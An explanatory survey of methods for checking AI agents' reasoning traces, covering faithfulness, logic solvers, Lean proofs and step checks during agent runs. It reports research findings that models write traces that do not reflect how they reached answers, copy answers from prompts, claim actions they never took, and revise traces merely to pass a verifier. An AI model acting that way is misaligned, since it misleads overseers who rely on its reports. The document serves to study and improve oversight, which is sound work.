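# Checking the reasoning of AI agents: automated step verification, redundancy and measures of faithfulness

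## Three different things a check can establish

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and acting on what they return. Before it answers or acts, the model usually writes out some working, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. Agents produce far more of this text than people have time to read, so developers check it with verifiers, which are programs or other language models that accept or reject a single step, a whole trace or a final result. The significance of an acceptance depends on which property the verifier tests.

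### The parts of a run

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a flight. The request is the task. The model writes some reasoning, calls a tool that searches for flights, receives a list as the tool result, reasons about the list, calls a second tool to make the booking, and sends the customer a message. Each inference in the trace and each tool call is a step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, calls one attempt at a task a trial and its complete record the transcript. The guide distinguishes both from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. In this example, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, even if the agent's last message confirms the booking.

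A developer reads an agent's trace to find where a failed run went wrong, while a user or an auditor reads it for grounds to rely on a run that seems to have gone well. To meet the second need, researchers on *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, a project of the US standards agency NIST, are building automatic probes that compare each citation in an agent's report with trusted documents and store the verdicts, with reasons, in an audit trail. Often a model, rather than a person, searches the trace for errors or signs of misconduct.

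These readers do not all see the same material. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) orders it by distance from the model's computation. The internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs, are closest. The raw trace is next, followed by the summary that some providers release in its place, and then the explanation on the user's screen. A summary can leave out the hedging and backtracking that a reader needs to judge confidence, and it can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

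### Three questions

The first thing a check can establish is whether each step in a run is valid, meaning that it follows from the task, the evidence and the earlier steps. In arithmetic or formal logic, a program can often decide this. For example, a logic solver can check a step that has been translated into formal logic. In most other fields, a model or a person has to judge whether the step is valid.

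A verifier can separately check whether the result is right by comparing the answer with a key, running a test suite or querying the database. Each method needs a standard, which may be faulty. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution than the expected one.

The third thing a check can establish is faithfulness, which means that the trace reflects what produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) counts a trace as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and separates this from validity because a model can rely on a mistake. There is no reference answer to check faithfulness against. Researchers have proposed formal conditions on how the answer depends on the trace and the prompt, but they have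 not agreed on a metric.

A school problem shows how the three differ. The task is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The usual derivation adds 25 and 144 to get 169, takes the square root to get a hypotenuse of 13, and sums the sides to get 30. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which the model writes that the hypotenuse is 16. Later the model adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides, without noting the change, and gets 30. Following the written steps would give 5 + 12 + 16 = 33. The result is right, one step is invalid, and the 13 came from some computation that the trace omits.

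Now suppose the prompt also contains the line "the answer is 30", and the model copies that number and then writes out the textbook derivation. Every step is valid and the result is right. A verifier that checked the steps and the result would find no errors, although the derivation had no part in producing the answer.

| Trace for the triangle | Steps valid? | Result right? | Trace reflects what produced the answer? |
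|---|---|---|---|
| Model computes 13, uses it, answers 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model writes 16, silently uses 13, answers 30 | No | Yes | No |
| Model takes 30 from the prompt, then writes the textbook derivation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model miscalculates 16, uses it, answers 33 | No | No | Yes |

Valid steps can also lead to a wrong result if the evidence is bad. An agent whose measuring tool returned 6 for the shorter leg could make no reasoning errors and still report the wrong perimeter, about 31.4.

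### How often the answers differ

Silent correction is common when researchers provoke it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models of the DeepSeek-R1 family on school mathematics problems with an error planted in the reasoning. In 55 to 78% of cases, the models gave the correct final answer while the error remained uncorrected in the trace. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. The models may have memorised answers to a public benchmark, or they may have solved the problem afresh when writing the answer. Either way, the visible steps are a poor guide to where the answer came from. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) classifies a recovery as faithful if the model identifies the error in its text, for example by writing that 16 was a mistake, and as unfaithful otherwise.

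Most errors that models make unprompted don't affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps in a trace draw on which earlier ones, then tracked where the invalid steps led. In reasoning models (those trained to write long traces), 79.6% of invalid steps never connected to the final answer, typically because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A language model mapped and graded the steps, with people checking samples, so the percentages are approximate. Still, a verifier that rejected every trace containing an invalid step would discard many correct answers.

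The opposite policy, trusting any run that ends well, also misses errors. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from three small models and reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of their correct answers, counting reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the study's own scale. For agents with tools, the closest evidence comes from *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which tested three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The study checked the official successes for broken rules, invented details and actions that the agent reported but never took. Between 27 and 78% of the successes, depending on the model, contained at least one violation. Excluding these successes also changed the ranking. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 0.68 to 0.61 on plain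 success, but lost by 0.16 to 0.27 when only successes without violations counted.

A good derivation looks the same whether the model used it to reach the answer or had already chosen the answer, so evidence that the answer came first has to come from inside the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict the final answers of two large models partway through their traces. Another model tried to predict the answer from the same partial text alone. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly need recall, the probes were accurate almost from the first lines, long before the answer could be predicted from the text. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probes and the text-only predictions both started near chance and improved together, most closely in DeepSeek-R1.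 Models therefore seem to use the trace to work out the answer when the problem requires it.

However, an answer that a probe can read is weaker evidence than it sounds. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not reproduce the early signal in a follow-up test on a model with 7 billion parameters, but does not treat this as a contradiction, because the test used a smaller model and a different way of reading the answer. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would later drop, the probe recovered that option 79% of the time and the eventual answer only 30%. Some of what a probe picks up may be what the model is about to write.

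The evidence for tool calls is causal. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from activations whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering the activations along the direction that encoded the decision flipped the model's behaviour in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new choice in the reasoning that followed.

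### Measuring a verifier

Four measures recur in this field. One example illustrates the first three, in which a verifier reads 200 traces, 150 of them right by the study's standard and 50 wrong.

The pass rate is the share of traces that the verifier accepts. If it accepts 80 of the 200, the pass rate is 40%.

Precision is the share of accepted traces that are in fact right. If 72 of those 80 are right, precision is 90%.

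A false acceptance is a wrong trace, step or result that the verifier passes. Here the verifier passed 8 of the 50 wrong traces, or 16%.

Pass rate and precision need to be reported together. A verifier that accepted everything would have a pass rate of 100% and a precision of 75%, because 150 of the 200 traces were right. *VeriCoT* (2025), a system that translates steps into logic, shows the trade-off between pass rate and precision on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles. It accepted 45.2% of traces with a precision of 94.1%, compared with 75.8% of all answers being correct. A version that did not supply missing premises reached 100% precision but accepted only 3.3% of traces.

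*VeriCoT* calculates precision as the share of passed traces whose final answer is correct. A trace that wrote 16 but used 13 and still reached the correct answer would therefore count as a success for the verifier if it passed, despite the invalid step. Cao and colleagues instead calculate precision as the share of runs flagged as violations that people confirmed. Their precision was 93.8 to 95.2% in a hand check of 131 airline cases. This figure doesn't measure how many violations the model judge missed.

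A jury of models can accept incorrect analyses even when it has the reference answer. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models grade security analyses, giving them the program code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. The jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. One analysis that it accepted unanimously claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for copying it. This is wrong because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

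The fourth measure, AUROC, is for verifiers that return a score instead of a verdict. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two wrong traces, the positives, have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right traces have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong trace scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one wrong and one right trace, so the AUROC is 0.75.

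*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on a model's activations predicted whether a trace was correct with an AUROC of 0.95, while a classifier that used only surface features of the text reached 0.59. This suggests that the activations carry a lot of information about correctness, but a reader who worked through the argument might do much better than the text classifier. A high AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold for accepting a trace, and both the pass rate and the number of false acceptances depend on that threshold.

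### Claims that rest on the trace

Researchers often mistake an answer to one of the three questions for an answer to another. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, and sorted them by how much each one depended on the trace accurately describing the model's computation. They asked whether proof that traces do not reflect the computation would invalidate a method, metric or safety argument in the paper, or only make the prose read worse. By this test, 21.7% of the papers made a central claim that depended on the trace being accurate. In 18.6% the claim concerned a method, such as diagnosing a model's errors by reading its reasoning, and in 3.1% it concerned safety or fitness for deployment.

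GPT-4o sorted the papers, reading excerpts of at most 12,000 characters from each. When the team classified 100 of the papers by hand, without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the two agreed to within one level (of five) in 80% of cases. GPT-4o tended to rate papers higher than the human annotator did. It placed ten papers in the top two levels that the annotator did not, mostly papers that used traces as a training signal without making any claim about interpretability. If the sample resembled the whole, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, and the annotator would have disagreed with nearly half of those placements. The true share of papers in those levels could well be closer to one in eight, before adding any that GPT-4o missed.

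The counts for high-stakes fields are smaller but more reliable, because the team added more automated and manual checks there. In medicine 14 of 35 papers depended on the trace in this way, in autonomous robotics 14 of 37, and in law and finance 3 of 13. A diagnostic system of this kind could give the right diagnosis, supported by medically valid steps, and still have reached it through a spurious correlation in its training data. If the trace didn't mention that correlation, a doctor who read it to learn when the system was likely to fail would miss this cause of failure.

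## Translating steps into logic and checking them with a solver

Agents write in ordinary language, so each step has to be translated into a formula before a logic solver can check it. A language model usually does this translation, which is called formalization.

A solver, such as the widely used Z3, then looks for a way to make a set of formulas all true at once. If the facts established so far and the new step cannot all be true together, the step contradicts the facts. If the facts and the step's negation cannot all be true together, the step must be true whenever the facts are, so it follows from them. If both combinations are possible, the facts neither prove nor rule out the step.

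### How VeriCoT checks a trace

*VeriCoT* applies these tests to a finished trace, whereas LogicTrack and some other systems check while the agent is still working. It keeps a list of established formulas, which starts empty, and handles each step in the same order:

1. **Formalize the step.** A language model writes the step as a formula, using the names and relations it defined for earlier steps. If these are not enough, the model adds new definitions and tries again, up to three times. A step that still has no formula counts as untranslatable.
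2. **Test for contradiction.** Z3 checks the formula against the list. If they conflict, the system records a contradiction and moves on.
3. **Test for entailment.** If the formula follows from the list, the system adds it to the list.
4. **Generate missing premises.** If the formula neither conflicts nor follows, a model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and formalizes them too. The system drops any premise that conflicts with the list and asks Z3 whether the rest are enough to support the step. If they are not, the step is ungrounded.
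5. **Judge the premises.** A model checks whether the source text supports each premise drawn from it, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. This stage is optional.

A trace passes only if every step does.

The worked example in *VeriCoT* uses a document that grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there is".

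| Step in the trace | Formula | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(Charlie, Bob) ∧ Parent(Bob, Charlie) | The question gives the same facts |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | Common sense: ∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | ∀x: (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y: (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x) | The document's rule, which is the same formula with age < 21 |
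| Charlie qualifies | Qualifies(Charlie) | The earlier steps |

The claim about Charlie's age shows why the system needs extra premises. The list contains a birth year but nothing that relates birth years to ages, so Z3 finds that the claim neither follows from the list nor contradicts it. A model then adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the claim now follows. The next step needs the document's rule, which covers everyone under 21 and so includes anyone aged 18 or under.

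Now suppose the trace includes the claim that Charlie is at most 15. According to *VeriCoT*, the system would report a contradiction with the premise about ages, but Z3 would find none in the printed formulas. That premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and an age of 14 satisfies both limits. Z3 would also find that "at most 15" does not follow, so the system would look for further premises and, if it found none that were enough, report the step as ungrounded.

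A contradiction also requires a lower limit, such as age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1. Someone born in 2005 is 17 or 18 during 2023, so adding this premise makes "at most 15" impossible.

The trace fails under either label, but the label affects what the system does next. When a step does not conflict with the list, the system searches for premises that would make the step follow, and it could accept a false one. For example, the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth minus 3 is false, but it conflicts with nothing on the list and would make "at most 15" follow. Only the model that judges the premises could reject it. Checking the final answer would not catch the error, because a 15-year-old who lives with a parent also qualifies.

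The judge rated 93.0% of the common-sense premises acceptable on a set of biomedical questions, but only 83.9% on a set of tax-law questions.

### How much an acceptance adds

The experiments covered 400 ProofWriter puzzles, 340 biomedical questions with research abstracts from BioASQ, and 367 questions about US tax law from SARA. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

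| Dataset | Pass rate | Right answers among accepted traces (precision) | Right answers among all traces | Right answers among rejected traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, about 24% of all answers are wrong, compared with only 6% of those with an accepted trace. The method suits these puzzles because their text is already close to logic, with rules such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit."

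On BioASQ, an acceptance raises the probability of a right answer by only 2.9 percentage points. The system accepted about 86 traces, so the gain is two or three answers and could easily be due to chance. The 7-point gain on SARA is roughly four answers out of about 56 accepted traces. A rejection is no more informative on these two datasets, since about four in five rejected traces end in a right answer.

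The system may separate valid steps from invalid ones better than the table suggests, because precision here counts right answers. Some rejected traces with right answers may contain errors that did not affect the answer.

### Why most traces stay unverified

A trace fails if any step fails. If each step independently had an 85% chance of passing, a five-step trace would pass only 44% of the time.

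The most common failure is an ungrounded step. One ProofWriter trace correctly derives that the mouse visits the rabbit, but it also includes a remark that the mouse eats the tiger and no other animal eats anything. The remark is false because the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. The trace fails even though the derivation doesn't use the remark. The system reported the remark as ungrounded rather than as a contradiction because Z3 works only with the facts a model has supplied, and no model had supplied the fact about the rabbit and the dog.

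Other steps are hard to translate into logic. A SARA trace included the statement that "there might be jurisdictional implications", a possibility that the system's logic cannot represent. But some rejected steps do contain real mistakes. A BioASQ trace included the statement that a certain channel in cell membranes lets through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, followed by the conclusion that the channel could deliver large polymer drugs, which are heavier than that.

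Most traces that pass depend on premise generation. Without it, the pass rate falls to 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA, and also drops sharply on ProofWriter, because ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated. On SARA, a baseline that translated steps directly without searching for premises reached 94.1% precision, compared with 87.0% for the full system, but it accepted only 4.8% of traces.

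Developers can also raise the pass rate by showing the model the errors and asking it to revise. On ProofWriter, this raised the pass rate from 45.2% to 60.1%, but precision fell to 90.1% and overall accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points. Some revisions only made the text easier to check. For example, the model repaired the SARA trace by deleting the sentence about jurisdiction. A trace rewritten to satisfy a verifier is also weaker evidence of how the model first reached the answer.

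Models can be trained to write checkable reasoning from the start. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to attach a structured record to each step of its prose. The record contains the step's conclusion in formal language, the logical rule used and the earlier steps it depends on. A prover checks every record, and the model receives the full reward only if the answer is right and all the records pass.

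On hard logic puzzles, a version of the model rewarded only for right answers answered 91.3% correctly, but only 22.0% of its outputs combined a right answer with sound reasoning. With the checked records, the figures were 93.0% and 76.1%. Another language model judged soundness, because the prover could not. The records may not cover everything in the prose, as Chen and colleagues point out, so a trace can pass the prover and still contain a bad argument.

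### Proving mathematical steps in Lean

Lean, a proof assistant, is a more expressive tool for mathematics. People or models write theorems and proofs in its language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check solutions to mathematics problems one step at a time.

GPT-4o turns each step into a small theorem, with the earlier facts as assumptions and the new claim as the goal. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. Each step ends in one of four states:

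- it needs no verification, for example because it only repeats something;
- formalization failed;
- formalization succeeded and the prover found a proof;
- formalization succeeded but the prover found no proof.

The last state is ambiguous because the step may be wrong, GPT-4o may have written a theorem that does not match the step, or the theorem may be true but too hard for the prover. Z3 can often give a more informative result by producing values that make the facts true and the step false.

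Because individual states are unreliable, Liu and colleagues trained a very small neural network to turn the whole sequence of states into a score. They combined this score with one from a model trained to grade steps, and used the result to pick the best of five solutions. For Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, a single attempt was right 49.1% of the time and a majority vote over five attempts was right 50.5% of the time. Picking solutions with the best existing grading model gave 58.1%, and using the combined score gave 60.0%. Using the Lean states alone gave 55.1%, even though the small network's input did not include the text of the solutions.

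The method loses coverage in both translation and proof. GPT-4o translated 30,809 of 43,652 steps (71%) into statements that Lean could read, and the prover proved 25,017 of these. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps the prover failed to prove. The gap is modest partly because a valid step can belong to a solution that goes wrong elsewhere. The checks also need roughly four to eight times as many model queries as a grading model does.

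A proof doesn't check whether the theorem translates the problem correctly. In one of the theorems, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step claims that the original price was $36. The theorem assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and the goal is to prove that the original price is 36. Lean confirms the division but not the conversion of "60% off" into "0.4 times", which is where a pupil would be most likely to slip. GPT-4o made that conversion when it wrote the theorem. If it had written 0.6 instead, a trace that made the same mistake and answered $24 would have received a valid proof.

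### Checking an agent's claims about code

Code has an exact meaning, which helps when checking an agent's claims about it. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check an agent that has searched a program's code and explained its answer to a question about it. A language model extracts the agent's claims as short formal facts, for example that a variable has no initial value at line 375 of one file and that its contents reach line 2538 of another. The program-analysis engine Soufflé then tests whether the facts establish the conclusion.

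A complete check would have to show two things:

- code semantics ⇒ agent's claims (what the code does makes the claims true);
- agent's claims ⇒ verification condition (the claims are enough to justify the answer).

Sistla and colleagues test only whether the claims justify the answer. They leave checking the claims against the code to future work, so a coherent argument based on an invented fact about the code could pass.

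The first experiment used 20 real bugs in which a program read a variable that had no value yet. The agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The verifier confirmed 18 of the 88 after a model made one attempt to extract the facts. With pooled results from five attempts, it confirmed 36, including at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. It confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations. Most failures happened because the model left out facts that the agent had plainly stated.

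In the second experiment, the agent judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong on 8 of 20 questions, and the verifier caught 6 of these errors but also rejected 3 right answers. In all 6, the agent had wrongly called two programs equivalent. In one case, the first program's loop checked that a position was inside the text before reading the character there, while the second program's loop read the character first and could run past the end.

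Of the agent's 12 answers of "equivalent", the verifier confirmed three, all of them right, and rejected nine, of which six were wrong and three right. It avoided confirming wrong answers by being conservative. For instance, it treats two functions with different names as different unless it has evidence that they match. The same caution explains the two errors it missed. The agent had called two equivalent programs different because it had not looked up a function, and the verifier reached the same result from the same incomplete code.

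The sample is small and favours the method. The team picked the 20 questions by hand, 15 of them because the analysis could fully represent the code in them. All six caught errors were among these 15.

### Errors in the translation

A solver checks a formula but does not check whether it means the same as the sentence it was translated from. Suppose a model had translated the benefits rule's "under 21" as age ≤ 21. Charlie would still qualify, and every step of the trace would still pass. The error would affect only applicants who were 21.

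In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which the solver gives the expected verdict on the wrong formula. They compared each formalization with a reference version and called the two equivalent only if each implied the other. Of 950 formalizations that models wrote for 197 problems, 260 (27%) produced the same verdict as the reference but were not equivalent to it.

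This is not a general rate of mistranslation, because the set excludes formalizations that did not run. Including them would raise the rate. Any departure from the reference also counts as a mismatch, even where another reading of the problem is reasonable. Still, the verdict alone does not help find these cases, because a wrong formalization and a right one with the same verdict get the same score. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 by definition.

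Other signals do better. Formalizing the problem five times and comparing the results gave an AUROC of 0.863. A model that Singh and colleagues trained to compare the problem with its formalization reached 0.961 on the same kind of data, but only 0.830 on FOLIO and 0.642 on LogicNLI, two logic datasets written in other formal styles. On a set of disputed cases, its scores predicted equivalence to the reference formalization well (0.907), but were worse at predicting how a panel of language models interpreted the original problem (0.679). The model had learned to match the reference, which sometimes differs from what a reader takes the text to mean.

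For mathematical steps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare their Lean statements with the original text, and it rated 18.6% of the statements as poor matches. All of these were valid Lean code, so the proof assistant did not flag them. The estimate also comes from a model, which may make errors of its own.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) points out that verification can succeed on the wrong specification if a requirement has two plausible readings and the model uses one without flagging the other. It uses a solver to test whether different formalizations of the same requirement are equivalent. Persistent disagreement suggests that the requirement is ambiguous, and the system then asks for clearer wording. *SymDiag* (2026) similarly makes two separate encodings of each reasoning step and holds back those that disagree. Neither method can detect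 a misreading that all the translations share.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives a sentence's possible readings by linguistic analysis instead of relying on a second translation by a model, and certifies the model's formula if it is equivalent to one of those readings. It abstains if the check is inconclusive. The guarantee depends on the assumption that a person would accept every reading the analysis produces. If the sentence is ambiguous, a certified formula may still not match the reading the writer intended.

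Even when the translation is right, the check can fail because a model handles the data. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a verifier that turns instructions into formal constraints and tests a model's output against them. The verifier wrongly accepted 23 outputs, in each case because GPT-4.1 had altered the output while passing it to the checking program, so the program approved a different text. Of the 18 outputs it wrongly rejected, 12 failed because GPT-4.1 misjudged constraints about meaning, and only one failed because GPT-4.1 had added a constraint not in the instructions. Developers could prevent the copying errors by using ordinary code to pass the text to the checking program.

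### When the translator solves the problem

The argument for using a solver assumes that the model only translates and the solver does the reasoning. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues tested this in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), using 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling problems, logic grids and block-stacking puzzles. They prompted each model to write a program that would find the answer and not to solve the problem itself. In 85% of the reasoning traces the model worked on the solution anyway, and this took up 24% of all the reasoning text.

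Usually this only wasted effort, because the program then searched for the answer independently. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) copied at least part of the answer from the trace, and 47 of these only printed an answer the model had already worked out. Suppose the task is to seat Ann, Bob and Cy in three chairs, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in the first chair. A program that prints "Ann, Bob, Cy" gives a correct answer, but no solver has checked it against the conditions.

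Testing a program's output does not reveal whether the program searched for the answer or just printed the one in the trace, as long as the answer in the trace is right. All 26 programs that printed a correct answer from the trace passed. When the answer in the trace was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently found a right answer.

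Warnings in the prompt reduced the behaviour by about a quarter. It was more effective to replace names, times and places with placeholders such as Person1 and T1 and supply the real values only when the program ran, because a model that never sees the values cannot write the answer into the program. On two scheduling tasks, the model wrote 97% less text working out the answer itself, with no loss of accuracy.

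Checking a finished trace has a similar weakness, which placeholders would not remove. When *VeriCoT* prompts a model for missing premises, the model's input includes the conclusion they have to support, so it is easier for the model to produce a premise that fits the step, whether or not the premise is true.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells a check of this kind as part of Amazon Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. A customer uploads a document such as a leave policy, and the system extracts logical rules and a set of variables from it. The customer reviews and tests these before using them. When a chatbot answers a question, a model translates the question and answer into values for the variables, and a solver checks those values against the rules.

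AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives a headline figure of "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". "Up to" makes this a best case. A verifier could also approve 99% of correct responses and still approve many wrong ones, so the figure does not give the false acceptance rate, which a bank or a hospital would most need to know.

According to AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a result of "valid" covers only what the policy's variables can express. Its example is a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the system may find the statement valid.

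Accuracy also depends on how well the model translates the conversation, which is affected by how the customer describes the variables. The service can report that a translation is ambiguous or that a problem is too complex, which may happen with exponents or irrational numbers. It doesn't protect against malicious instructions hidden in the text, because it checks whatever text it receives. It returns its findings without blocking anything, so the customer's software has to handle them.

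The design formalizes the rules separately from the answers. The rules rarely change, so people can inspect them once and correct them. Each new answer has to be translated separately, usually without human review, and a translation error can make a wrong answer pass the solver's check.

### Agreeing on the formal statement first

A solver or proof assistant gives its strongest guarantee when people fix the formal statement before the model starts work. Much of the AI-written mathematics of 2026 took this form, with a theorem stated in Lean and a proof that Lean's kernel could check. Mathematicians still have to check that the theorem and its definitions match what they intended. But these are usually far shorter than the proof, and once they are right, no mistake in the model's informal reasoning can make the kernel accept a false theorem.

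*Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic checks on the output of neural networks, cites a system that solved 95.08% of miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematics problems already stated in formal language. The remaining 5% have no accepted proof, which lowers the system's pass rate but not its precision. *Position* notes that if a learned model did the final check instead, the guarantee would be only probabilistic.

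Liu and colleagues use the same kernel to check ordinary solutions, but they have a model write a new theorem for every step. Nobody has agreed that these theorems are the right ones, and in a long solution the model has dozens of chances to state a wrong one.

Agents' tasks often fall between these cases. An airline can write its refund rules as formulas once and have its staff check them. When an agent issues a refund, the tool call contains the amount and the booking number as separate fields, so a program can look up the booking and apply the rules without translating any prose. If the agent justifies the refund by saying that crew illness caused the flight's cancellation, the program can check that claim only if the airline's records have a field for the cause.

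## Checking while the agent is still working

A verifier that reads a finished trace can stop people from relying on a bad result, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, another process adds a line near the top, and the agent then replaces lines 40 to 52. The replacement lands one line off without an error message, and the agent plans its next edits for a file that no longer matches its reasoning.

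*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested edits to Python files after a one-line shift. Edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error, which Althoubi calls a silent failure. Edits that quoted the exact code they were replacing were never applied in the wrong place, provided the editing program rejected ambiguous matches.

### Choosing when to check

A developer can check the finished run, every step, or only the actions that change something. Checking the finished run is enough when it produces only text that nobody has used yet. Checking every step finds errors earliest, but many steps are searches and lookups, which don't change any data.

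Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, argue for checking at the point where an error would become permanent. In their SpecAgent system, a small model looks things up freely, because a mistaken lookup can be deleted from the agent's history. When the small model proposes an action that changes data, such as altering an order, SpecAgent holds it until a much larger model has read the steps that led to it.

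On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the pair and the large model working alone each solved 86.0% of tasks, but the large model alone took more than twice as long. On the shop tasks, the pair solved 87.7% and the large model 88.6%. Wang and colleagues then had the large model also review either the replies to customers or every batch of lookups in the shop runs. Calls to the large model more than tripled, runs took 2.5 to 3 times as long, and the pair solved fewer tasks. Still, a reply that promises a refund is also hard to take back, so developers have to decide which actions count as irreversible.

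Even before an irreversible action, a check may not be worth making. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) calculates the range of stakes in which a check can help. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposed actions are wrong, and a verifier rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The chance that an action is wrong is then 2.4% if the verifier accepts it and 47% if the verifier rejects it. Suppose also that handing the case to a person costs $5.

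- If a mistake costs less than about $11, the agent should act even after a rejection, so the check changes nothing.
- If a mistake costs more than about $208, the case should go to a person even after an acceptance, because a 2.4% risk of that loss exceeds $5.
- If a mistake costs $50, the check saves $3.15 per action on average, minus its own cost.

The upper limit disappears only for a verifier that never accepts a wrong action.

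### LogicTrack: going back after a failed step

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each reasoning step before the model builds on it. They prompt the model to write every step in three parts:

- the context, which consists of premises from the task and conclusions of earlier steps;
- the explanation, which is background knowledge the step relies on, such as "a father is a parent";
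- the conclusion, which is the new claim.

GPT-4o-mini translates the parts into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the context and explanation together entail the conclusion. The system then gives the step a score:

score = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × solver verdict

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Grounding is 1 if the context comes from the task's premises rather than from the claim under test, the background knowledge is acceptable, and the formulas do not contradict each other. Otherwise it is 0. The solver verdict is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the context refutes it or no usable formula exists. If Z3 cannot decide either way, the step gets partial credit, α, because it may still be sound.

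The system accepts a step if it scores at least 0.8 and the average score over all steps so far is at least 0.5. With λ and α both set to 0.5, for example, a grounded but undecided step would score 0.75 and fail. When a step fails, the system removes it, gives the model the accepted steps and a short account of what went wrong, and has it continue from there. If two regenerations also fail, the system keeps the highest-scoring attempt, so a finished trace can still contain steps that failed the check.

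Each attempt at a step needs at least one model call to translate it and one to judge its grounding. Checking a ten-step trace therefore adds at least 20 calls, or about 60 if the model has to regenerate every step twice.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight datasets with three measures: accuracy, the share of unverified steps, and accuracy weighted by the share of verified steps. LogicTrack did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting in 133 of 168 comparisons. But 104 of these gains were on the two measures that depend on the share of verified steps, which the search is designed to increase. Accuracy rose in 29 of 56 comparisons, stayed the same in 9 and fell in 18.

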